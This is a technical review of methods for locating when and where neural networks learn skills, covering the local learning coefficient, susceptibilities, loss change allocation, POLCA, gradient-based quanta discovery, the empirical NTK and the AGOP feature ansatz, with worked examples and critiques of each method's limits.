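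The LLC also fell in a second experiment, on a transformer with 50,000 weights that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its context. It fell as many of the network's normalisation weights went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The LLC showed clear stage boundaries in this run, but Hessian statistics did not.

### One head or one kind of data

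An LLC for the whole network can help show when the network changed, but not which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) restricts the LLC in two ways. The first is to vary only the weights of a chosen part, such as an attention head, and keep the rest fixed. The second is to measure the loss on only one kind of data, such as computer code.

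In the same kind of two-layer transformer, the curves for individual heads diverged during training. Barez and colleagues report that heads of the same type ended up with similar values and similarly shaped curves, although nobody had specified the types beforehand. Heads with high values tended to memorise many multigrams, which are common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. Heads with low values tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. On code, disturbing the second layer's multigram heads raised the loss much less than disturbing the induction heads. The method also revealed a previously undescribed multigram circuit.

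Barez and colleagues note that refined LLCs take a lot of compute to estimate and that researchers had demonstrated them only on toy models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) have since tried the approach on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. They first removed or altered components and measured the effect, which identified 26 heads and MLPs that help the model close brackets. They then compared the loss surface around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs with the damage from removing it.

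At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the components much as removal did, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16. The estimates also added little information beyond curvature. At the settings used for this ranking, they had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of the Fisher information from the previous section. In a separate check on 33 components, everything beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the typical estimate. The difference between w² and w⁴ therefore mattered very little near these checkpoints.

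The results over time are more important for locating a change. Ji and colleagues used the curvature to estimate how many directions the data constrained in each component. Changes in this estimate from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of removing the component outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 inside it. They attribute the low correlation to circuit components growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain. For example, the loss ½s²(w − 1)² has an LLC of 1/2 for any positive s, but setting w to zero raises the loss by ½s², so a component can become far more important without its LLC changing.

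### Cost and sampler settings

Ji and colleagues also ran the usual SGLD method on every component, every layer and the full model at all 154 checkpoints. This produced 49,588 estimates and took about 16 million sampler steps at their settings. Each step used a batch of eight short strings.

The samples strayed far from the checkpoints. In a test on five components and the full model, weights typically moved by 4.8 times the average size of the weights in their matrix. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing uniformly from the vocabulary, so the sampler was mostly measuring broken models. With the standard settings of devinterp, a software library for these methods (γ = 100, nβ = 636 and a step size of 0.00001), the weights still moved by three times their average size, and nearly all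 the estimates were negative. Keeping the movement to 5% would have needed a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss hardly affects where the sampler goes.

Even these distant samples carried some information. During training, Pythia-1B develops a feature for the distance back to the last unclosed bracket. The SGLD estimates followed its growth with a median correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.39 for the empirical Fisher. But from one checkpoint to the next, changes in the estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with changes in the feature, so the estimates rose with the feature but didn't show when it grew.

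Smaller networks have similar problems. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) used 10,000 sampling steps per estimate and step sizes chosen by hand, because a poor step size could send the sampler into a different solution with a lower loss. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings taken from another network gave an LLC of 157 ± 57, while an estimate for one block of the same network gave 147 ± 2. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative at every setting tried.

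Rankings are more reliable than absolute values. When Ji and colleagues averaged only the last 60 samples instead of all samples, the typical estimate nearly doubled, but the order of the components stayed almost the same. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore keep the sampler settings fixed and be repeated with a second group of settings, because a plateau that appears with only one group may come from the sampler.

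### Susceptibilities

The LLC shows how tightly the data constrain a component, but not which data are responsible. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, approach this by asking how the measurement would respond if the training data changed slightly. They mix a small fraction h of other data into the original distribution, and define φ as the rise in loss from moving only one component's weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ:

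χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0.

There is no need to retrain the model or even to sample again with the new data, because this derivative equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and the covariance is over samples from the original distribution. The new data can even be a single token in its context.

Suppose two samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one token by 0.5 and 1.1. The token's loss rises by 0.4 and 0.8 more than the overall loss. The covariance between the overall rise and this extra rise is 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means changes that damage the head tend to make this token less likely, which suggests the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests the head makes the token harder to predict.

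The 3-million-weight transformer has 16 heads, so each token in context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) turned these lists into two-dimensional maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At step 900, the tokens formed a thin band with little order. By step 49,900, word endings, numbers, brackets and repeated sequences occupied different parts of the map. The repeated sequences separated from the rest as the induction heads formed. A group of spaces and line breaks also split off, which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed structure for counting spacing tokens.

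The maps looked similar for all four random seeds, but they exaggerate the differences between tokens. A single pattern shared across the heads explained 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end, so all the specialisation is in the small remainder. UMAP, the method used to make the maps, can also distort distances between groups.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, avoided that problem by grouping the susceptibilities directly. They computed them for 780,000 tokens in context with Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, using a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight. After removing the shared pattern, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few links to other tokens. They found 510 clusters, including sentence openings, the exponent 2 in formulas, and full stops inside numbers, separate from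 those that end sentences. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders found in a larger Pythia model, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But the clusters come from a trained model, so they don't show when each pattern appeared.

### Prediction in advance

The LLC would be most useful if it changed before a new ability appeared. In the small transformer, it fell during LM3, before the induction heads formed. But Hoogland and colleagues found the plateaus by smoothing the finished curve, and a plateau is recognisable only after the curve starts to move again. Someone watching the LLC fall during training also wouldn't have known what the fall meant, since a similar fall in the regression model accompanied a loss of robustness.

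In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective". Researchers have detected transitions in completed runs and matched them to known events, but have not yet predicted a transition before it happened. The Pythia-1B study is also retrospective, because it used saved checkpoints.

Wang and Murfet (2026) came closest to a forecast in *Patterning*. They used susceptibilities to predict how changing the training data would affect a model, then retrained it to check. In the 3-million-weight transformer, they identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads, multiplied those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads hardly formed at 0. They formed sooner at 2 and 4, and the models trained at 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. This supports a causal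 link between those tokens and the heads. However, many of the tokens were part of repeated sequences, so anyone who knew how induction heads work could have made the same prediction.

In their second experiment, a transformer had to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but the training data also fitted a simpler rule, that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Accuracy on strings where the two rules give different answers averaged 0.31 over 100 models. Wang and Murfet then added training strings that should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so make models less likely to learn it. The LLC rose, all 100 retrained models learned the counting rule, and average accuracy fell to 0.004.

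Wang and Murfet then added strings meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Average accuracy rose to 0.50, as they had hoped, but not for the reason they predicted, because the LLC fell for both solutions, and more for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large, since a susceptibility describes the response to an infinitesimal change.

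## Splitting the loss curve to find skills learned at different times

The local learning coefficient shows only the largest changes in a network, and researchers usually recognise these changes after training. The loss curve averages over every example in the data, which hides detail. Researchers can recover some of that detail by splitting the curve, first by example and then by the direction of the weight changes.

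### How an average hides sudden changes

Suppose a network has to learn 100 equally common skills and learns one every 100 steps. When it learns a skill, the loss on the examples that need that skill drops suddenly from 1 to 0, but the average loss drops by only 0.01. Over 10,000 steps, the average loss curve therefore looks like a straight line.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in small networks that learned 500 tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The relevant bits differed between tasks, and some tasks were far more common than others. The loss on each task stayed level for a while and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti,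 Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), which used 64 similar tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task.

Following each example's own loss is not enough when an example needs several skills. Minniti and colleagues also built tasks with two parts, in which the answer is 0 only if both parts equal 1. A network that has learned only one part can determine the answer when that part is 0, but when it is 1, the answer depends on the part it hasn't learned. In one of these tasks, the loss fell to a plateau of about half a bit, as expected, then dropped sharply when the network learned the other part.

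Most tokens in ordinary text seem to need several skills too. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across language models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but more often it fell at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or many. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

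Even a drop visible in the average can contain more than one change. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Its loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. At the start of the fall, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words. Accuracy on a grammar test rose sharply only later in the same fall. When the researchers suppressed the attention pattern throughout training, the grammatical ability did not appear.

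Chen and colleagues knew which abilities to test. With enough tests, researchers can also compare models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of nine models on 91 simple tasks and found that the models reached fixed accuracy levels in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But tests like these can't reveal a skill that nobody thought to test. Splitting the loss is an attempt to find such skills.

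### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced Loss Change Allocation (LCA), which divides each change in the loss among the network's weights. The change in loss over a whole training run equals the gradient added up along the path the weights took:

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L · dθ.

For one short step this becomes

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢΔθᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i and Δθᵢ is how far that weight moved. The product gᵢΔθᵢ is the weight's allocation. A negative value means that its movement lowered the loss.

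If a network has two weights, a gradient of (2, −1) and a movement of (−0.1, −0.05), the first weight contributes 2 × −0.1 = −0.2 to the change in loss and the second contributes −1 × −0.05 = +0.05. The loss falls by about 0.15, even though the second weight moved in a direction that raises it. This can happen because LCA uses the gradient over the whole training set, while the optimizer uses small batches and momentum.

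We can also describe the same step along two diagonal axes, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The gradient has components of 0.71 and 2.12 along them, and the movement has components of −0.106 and −0.035. The two products are both −0.075, so the total is still −0.15, but both directions now reduce the loss equally. If one axis pointed along the gradient, LCA would assign the whole −0.15 to it and nothing to the other. The choice of axes changes how LCA divides the total, but not the total itself.

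Individual weights were poorly suited to tracking what a network learns. In the image classifiers that Lan and colleagues studied, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss lowered it at an average step. In one of them, a 20-layer network, the typical weight reversed direction about every seven steps. Adding up the allocations over larger parts of the network gave clearer results. In a classifier of handwritten digits, one neuron lowered the loss mainly on zeros, and another on zeros and eights.

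The sums for whole layers are easy to misread, though. In the 20-layer network, the last layer raised the loss during training, and the network trained better when the researchers froze that layer at its random starting values. In a different network, the last layer also raised the loss, but freezing it made the final loss worse. A positive allocation therefore doesn't show that freezing that part would help, since the other parts would then learn differently. The layers are also hard to separate by when they learn. In a three-layer digit classifier, 12 of the 20 steps at which each layer learned most were the same for all three.

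The formula also assumes that the gradient stays constant during a step. If the loss is w² and w moves from 1 to 0.5, the gradient at the start is 2, so the formula gives a change of −1, but the true change is −0.75. Across the networks that Lan and colleagues tested, this error made the total fall in loss look 75% to 4,250% larger than it was. They corrected it by also computing the gradient at the middle and end of each step and averaging the three with weights of 1, 4 and 1. In the example, the gradients are 2, 1.5 and 1, and their weighted average is 1.5, so the formula gives the correct change of −0.75. The correction brought the total error below 0.3%.

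Each of these gradients requires a pass through the whole training set. For the 20-layer network, which has only 273,000 weights, this took 18 to 20 seconds per training step on one graphics processor, or more than a day for 5,000 steps. Other papers have still used the idea. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019), which appeared slightly earlier, divided the loss in the same way to find which weights made a network forget an old task while learning a new one. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applied LCA to translation models.

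### POLCA

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) changed LCA in two main ways. They allocated loss changes to a small number of chosen directions in weight space instead of to individual weights, and they did this separately for each example. They call this method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

The directions come from the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, along which the loss curves most sharply. At the first checkpoint, the method takes the leading eigenvector. At each later checkpoint, it removes the directions already chosen and takes the leading eigenvector of what remains, so all the directions are perpendicular. For a model with 9.5 million weights, the full Hessian would have 90 trillion entries. The method doesn't need to write it out, only to compute its product with a vector, which measures how the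 gradient changes when the weights move slightly along that vector.

Training often bounces back and forth along sharply curved directions. Suppose the loss along one direction is 5a², the learning rate is 0.2 and a starts at 1. The gradient is 10, so the step is −2 and a lands on −1. The next step takes it back to 1, and a keeps alternating between the two values while the loss stays at 5. To exclude such directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard any direction whose allocations, averaged over the examples, add up to an increase in loss by the last checkpoint.

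The same example shows why they add a second-order term. LCA's simple formula gives the step from 1 to −1 an allocation of 10 × −2 = −20, although the loss is 5 before and after. For an example x and a direction b, POLCA uses

(b·gₓ)(b·Δθ) + ½λₓ(b·Δθ)²,

where gₓ is the gradient of the loss on that example and λₓ is the curvature of that loss along b. In the bouncing direction the curvature is 10, so the second term is ½ × 10 × 4 = 20, and the two terms cancel as they should.

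Computing λₓ exactly for every example would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it. They divide the change in the example's gradient along b by the change in the average gradient, then multiply this ratio by the average curvature along b. If the average curvature correctly predicts the change in the average gradient, the whole formula reduces to averaging the example's gradients at the two checkpoints and multiplying by the movement.

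For each direction, an example has a curve called the projected loss, which is the running sum of its allocations along that direction across checkpoints. The researchers drop the examples whose projected loss rises overall, then group the rest with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that puts similar curves together and leaves out those that fit no group. Because they cluster each direction separately, the same token can belong to one group for its grammar and another for its meaning. Each group contains examples whose loss responded to movement along the direction, but finding the examples that caused the movement requires the tracing methods of a later section.

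### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

To date a sudden change in a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues use a formula from Chen and colleagues:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This compares the slope just after t with the slope just before it. A group of examples has a hidden breakthrough if its members' average date falls after the overall loss has flattened out. In the addition experiment below, that point was step 1,000, and Δ was 100 steps.

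Chen and colleagues applied the formula to accuracy, which rises, so it found the start of the rise. If the same formula is applied to a loss, it finds the end of a drop. For example, if the loss at four checkpoints is 1, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives −1 at the second checkpoint and +1 at the third, so it picks the third. This makes little difference when the drop is short.

A more serious problem is that the formula always returns a date, however small the change. If a projected loss were pure noise over 10,000 steps, its sharpest bend would fall after step 1,000 about 90% of the time. A group of such curves would almost certainly count as having a hidden breakthrough. Requiring a minimum size for the change would prevent this, but the definition doesn't include one.

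### The addition experiment

In their main test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model wrote each sum as four digits. It had to learn to produce each digit and to recognize when to carry a 1 from the column to the right. The researchers followed 5,000 output digits through training, chose 50 directions from checkpoints 200 steps apart, and checked whether any group consisted mainly of digits that needed a carry.

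| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carry examples in a group | Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Fisher information along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 0.284 |
| Loss Change Allocation | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA without the second-order term | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

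Grouping by the actual loss separated the digit positions but not the carries. If the digits are random, a carry reaches the tens column 45% of the time and the hundreds column 49.5% of the time, so a carry share of 51.4% is close to what grouping by position alone would give. POLCA's best group was almost all carries and contained 74% of the carry examples that the clustering did not set aside as outliers. The group's projected loss changed suddenly, while the actual loss on the same examples was much smoother.

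The comparison favours POLCA in several ways. The actual loss produced one set of groups, but POLCA produced a set for each direction, and the table shows the best group from any of them. The researchers chose the clustering settings and the type of direction because they worked well on this task. Their version of LCA covered only the 50 largest weights at the end of training, so it gives little information about the other 9 million or so. They also chose step 1,000 because the actual loss had flattened by then, so the zero in the first row is unsurprising.

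Random directions found the carry skill nearly as well as the Hessian directions, so most of that success seems to come from splitting each example's loss, whichever directions are used. But only 3% of the groups from random directions had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 36% for the Hessian directions. This suggests that the definition does not simply count noise as a breakthrough. However, training oscillates most along the Hessian directions, so noise may still account for some of the 36%.

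Small differences between the rows are probably not meaningful. When the researchers built the Hessian directions from the same checkpoints in shuffled order, the highest carry share fell from 0.973 to 0.856, below the figure for random directions. The second-order term also made little difference here. An appendix describes the curves with and without it as very similar but gives their average cosine similarity as 0.0005 and their distance as 0.99987, so the two column labels are almost certainly swapped.

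### The Wikipedia experiment

For the second test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss had increased. They labeled each group automatically, using the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of the group at a given position. For example, a group in which most tokens follow a comma would get the label "one token after punctuation".

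Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one group with a simple label. The paper gives no chance baseline for this figure. Random groups of tokens would also pass sometimes, because some parts of speech are very common, each direction could have several groups, and each group had four positions that might qualify. Applying the same rule to random groups of equal size, or to groups from random directions, would provide a baseline.

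Individual groups are more persuasive. One contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. One direction separated noun phrases that rename the preceding noun, as in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar phrases that do not, such as list items. The projected loss fell for one of these two groups as it rose for the other, so the same weight movement helped one and hurt the other. Groups based on the actual loss showed sudden changes only very early in training. They revealed only a simpler skill, completing nouns that span several tokens.

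The researchers refined these labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each group. They did not test in either experiment whether undoing the movement along a direction made the model lose the corresponding skill. POLCA's groups are therefore hypotheses about what the model learned, which other methods have to confirm.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients in a finished model

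An older method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), finds groups of related tokens without checkpoints. Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn discrete skills, which they call quanta, and developed QDG to look for them in a trained model. If two predictions depend on the same part of the network, their losses should be sensitive to the same weights, so their gradients should point in similar directions.

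QDG computes the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers, and scales every gradient to length one. The dot product of two scaled gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, c. QDG converts it to a similarity of

1 − arccos(c)/π,

which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. Spectral clustering then divides the tokens into groups with high similarity inside each group.

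Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights apart from its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1, excluding those it could have copied from earlier in the text, and sorted them into 400 groups. Many groups were coherent. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. In most groups, the predicted tokens were identical, but the researchers judged that the reason for predicting them was usually the same too. Liu and colleagues, however, write that the groups often do not match interpretable skills.

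QDG compares gradients across all the included weights at one moment, so it can suggest which skills a finished model has but not when the model learned them. It would also miss skills the model has only partly learned, because it starts from tokens the model already predicts almost perfectly. It puts each token in exactly one group, which Michaud and colleagues admit is probably unrealistic. POLCA allows several groups per token and shows when skills were learned, but it examines only the directions someone has chosen.

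QDG gives imperfect results even on the 500 bit-counting tasks, where the right answer is known. Examples from the same task had more similar gradients on average, but the sizes of the groups did not match how common the tasks were. The method also needs a lot of storage, about 760 gigabytes for 10,000 gradients from a model with 19 million weights, at four bytes per number. Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as neither very principled nor scalable.

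Minniti and colleagues have since combined gradient comparisons with checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they take the dot product of each prediction's gradient with the average gradient, which estimates how much the next update will lower the loss on that prediction. They then group the predictions whose losses fall at the same times. In a small transformer that learned to write numbers such as 346 in words, they found 13 candidate skills. The model learned three of them almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint and most of the others between steps 250 and 1,500. No one has yet tried the method on ordinary text.

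### Gradual learning

These methods work best if networks learn in discrete steps, but some learning is gradual. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) studied transformers that solve algebra problems from facts in the prompt. Their loss dropped sharply as they learned to copy facts, but the abilities to recognise an identity element and to work by elimination appeared together, without a sharp transition. Barez and colleagues describe a case where even a sharp change in overall performance came from many attention heads that each developed gradually. Knowing exactly when such a change happened would not reveal which heads were responsible.

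A method that looks for stages may find them even in smooth training. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarised each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states. For networks learning modular addition, the states were informative, because runs that passed through different states generalised at different speeds. But the method also divided the smooth training of an image classifier into states, and all 40 runs passed through them in the same order. A division into stages is therefore weak evidence for sudden learning unless the curves themselves bend sharply.

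### Using POLCA on larger models

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA only on the two small language models. One obstacle to using it on larger models is the computation needed to find the Hessian directions, since each eigenvector takes many Hessian-vector products.

POLCA also needs many checkpoints. In the addition experiment, the researchers computed POLCA values every 20 steps according to the main text, but every 5 according to the list of settings. At 20 steps, a 10,000-step run needs 500 checkpoints, which would take up about 19 gigabytes for the addition model and 14 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Saving fewer checkpoints makes the dates for when skills were learned less precise and the loss allocations less accurate. If the weights move along some direction and return before the next checkpoint, POLCA records no movement.

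Superposition is a separate problem that more compute would not solve. The Hessian directions are perpendicular by construction, so one direction can mix several overlapping skills, as a singular vector of a weight difference can. The addition model's 50 directions are also a tiny part of a 9.5-million-dimensional space, and the paper does not report how much of the actual change in loss they account for.

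Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question. One candidate is the leading directions of recent weight updates, which take less compute to find because they require no second derivatives. Xu used them to split the loss of a network with 315,000 weights that learned three arithmetic tasks. But Xu's method also requires an estimate of how stable each direction is, which was reliable only with a large enough window of checkpoints. Using these directions would therefore still require a dense record of training.

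## Finding features from gradient statistics

Quanta Discovery from Gradients groups tokens whose losses depend on the same weights. Two similar methods use the network's output instead of its loss. Each computes a matrix whose eigenvectors can help identify features. The matrices are easy to confuse because both consist of products of gradients.

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) uses gradients with respect to the weights. If f(x) is one of the network's outputs, the entry for two inputs x and x′ is

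K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′).

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) uses gradients with respect to the input, averaged over n examples:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(xᵢ) ∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ.

| | eNTK | AGOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output with respect to | the weights | the input |
| Size, for n examples with d coordinates each | n × n for each output | d × d |
| An eigenvector contains one number for each | example | input coordinate |

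The AGOP also works inside a network, with a layer's incoming activations in place of the input.

### A model with two inputs

In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slope with respect to each weight is the matching input, so the eNTK contains the dot products of the examples. For the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), it equals diag(1, 4). The slope with respect to each input is the matching weight, so with weights (3, 0) the AGOP is diag(9, 0). Its leading eigenvector points along the first input, the only one that affects the output. The eNTK's leading eigenvector corresponds to the second example, for which the output is zero. The eNTK doesn't depend on the weights in this model, so it contains no information about what the model has learned.

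A second layer changes this. The model f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with a = 1 computes the same function, but its eNTK is

K(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + a²(x·x′),

which gives diag(10, 4). The first example now comes out on top. The AGOP is still diag(9, 0), because it depends only on the function and the examples. The eNTK also depends on how the network computes the function.

One step of gradient descent on x′ changes the output for x by about −ηK(x, x′) times the slope of the loss with respect to the output for x′. The eNTK therefore measures how much training on one example changes the output for another. If the loss is half the squared error, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. At a learning rate of 0.05, one step would remove about half of the two-layer model's error on the first example and a fifth of its error on the second.

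If the weights barely move during training, K stays fixed and determines the final function exactly. Networks that learn new features don't meet this condition. According to the eNTK hypothesis, the same formula can still approximate the trained network if K is computed at the end of training. The hypothesis has held in some tests, but nobody knows in general when it will hold.

### Matching eigenvectors to known features

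If the hypothesis holds, the leading eigenvectors should contain most of the features the network uses. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested this on networks with known features. Lin listed a feature's values on all the examples and took the absolute cosine similarity between that list and an eigenvector. For example, if the first two of four texts are in French, the feature for French is (1, 1, 0, 0), and its similarity to the eigenvector (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0) is 0.995.

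Lin first used a standard toy model of superposition, which compresses 50 features into as few as ten hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. In every version Lin tried, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th. An earlier drop separated the features the network could reconstruct from those it could not. Lin could therefore count the features from the eigenvalues without any labels, even with only ten neurons.

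To match the eigenvectors to the features, Lin had to rescale the gradients, because the loss gave some features more importance than others. With the rescaling that the theory calls for, the leading eigenvectors matched only the important features. With a weaker rescaling, which Lin found by trying several values, they matched nearly all 50 features one to one. Choosing that value required already having the list of features. The task was also unusually easy because the network had a separate output for each feature.

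The second test was addition modulo 29, in a network with 512 hidden neurons that square their inputs. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already derived exactly which waves such a network uses. Lin found two groups of 56 large eigenvalues after training. The eigenvectors in the first group were mixtures of waves in the two numbers a and b, and those in the second were mixtures of waves in a + b and a − b. Lin separated the waves by how smoothly they varied from one number to the next. After this separation, the match scores were 27.54 and 26.53 out of 28.

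These scores make the method look more powerful than it was. A function of one number that averages zero over 29 values has 28 free values, so such functions of a and such functions of b together span 56 dimensions, which is the size of the first group. Sorting that space by smoothness produces waves whether or not the network uses them. The first group also existed before training, because the inputs encode which number is a and which is b.

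The second group is more informative because it shows that training singled out the sum a + b and the difference a − b. The difference comes from the squaring, since squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces waves in both a + b and a − b.

### Changes in the eNTK during training

The second group of large eigenvalues appeared around epoch 90, just as the network began to generalise. Its eigenvectors had started to line up with the sum and difference waves well before that, and continued to afterwards. But Lin could see this early alignment only by comparing the eigenvectors with those waves. Lin could track the eigenvalues without that comparison, but they signalled generalisation no earlier than test accuracy did. Xu's update-spectrum detector has the same problem.

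A simpler measure is the distance between the current eNTK and the one at the start of training. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), this distance stayed negligible until a two-layer network had fitted its training data, then grew dramatically. The growth shows that the network has started to change its features, but not which ones. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) makes a similar criticism of several eNTK studies, including Lin's, arguing that they establish that features change without identifying the cause.

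A network can generalise late without learning new features. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) compares the last layer's eNTK with the correct labels to measure how well the current features guide the last layer towards the right answers. In a well-known case of grokking on a small set of handwritten digits, it attributes the delay to how the last layer uses the features rather than to the features themselves.

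### From toy networks to a language model

The eNTK of a single layer has a simple form. As with the loss, the gradient for one example is an outer product, kxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and k is the slope of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

(k·k′)(x·x′).

The first factor compares how the rest of the network uses the activations, and the second compares the activations themselves, as principal component analysis does. In the last layer, k is the same for every input, so the eNTK contains no information beyond the activations. Any advantage over studying the activations directly has to come from earlier layers.

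Lin tried this on Gemma 3 270M, a language model with 270 million weights, using passages from children's stories. An automatic tagger supplied 14 grammatical features to compare with the eigenvectors. For one eigenvector in layer 16, the 20 highest-scoring passages all stopped just before an infinitive, such as after "wanted to". For one in layer 15, they stopped before a past-tense verb. A person could recognise both patterns without the tagger. However, Lin chose these examples because they were especially clear, and the evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the model relies on these eigenvectors.

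### The neural feature ansatz

The AGOP became prominent through a conjecture about weights. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in a trained network each layer's WᵀW is proportional to its AGOP. Later versions allow a power of the AGOP:

WᵀW ∝ G^α.

This is the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the input directions in the SVD of W, so if the ansatz holds, a layer amplifies the directions that most affect the network's output.

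Training on a single example shows why this might be true. If W starts at zero, every update has the form δxᵀ with the same x, so W always equals uxᵀ for some vector u. WᵀW is then a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is Wᵀk = (u·k)x, so the AGOP is also a multiple of xxᵀ.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers. They subtracted the starting weights, so they were testing ΔWᵀΔW, where ΔW is the change in the weights during training. Its median correlation with the AGOP was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

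In the face experiments, a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy unexpectedly had its largest AGOP entries around the eyes. Giving every test image the same lips reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, but replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. In another experiment, the colour of a small star in the corner indicated whether a picture showed a plane or a truck. Test accuracy stayed near 80% even after the network fitted nearly all its training images, then rose to 99.38% when the star appeared in WᵀW. In both cases, the matrix entries corresponded to pixels, so they showed where the feature was without any labels.

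### Where the ansatz fails

Part of the correlation is automatic because W appears on both sides of the ansatz. By the chain rule, the AGOP equals WᵀMW, where M is the average of kkᵀ. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that the AGOP matches WᵀW on average for any first-layer weights if the later layers are random and extremely wide. A match therefore doesn't prove that the layer has learned anything. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) attribute the correlation that develops in training to gradient updates, which align W's output directions with the vectors k.

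The right power depends on the network's depth. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that α = 1/L for L linear layers that start in balance and train in very small steps. For example, if three layers each multiply their input by 2, the output's slope is 8 and the AGOP is 8² = 64. The cube root of 64 is 4, which is the square of the first layer's weight. With weight decay, layers that start out of balance approach the same relation.

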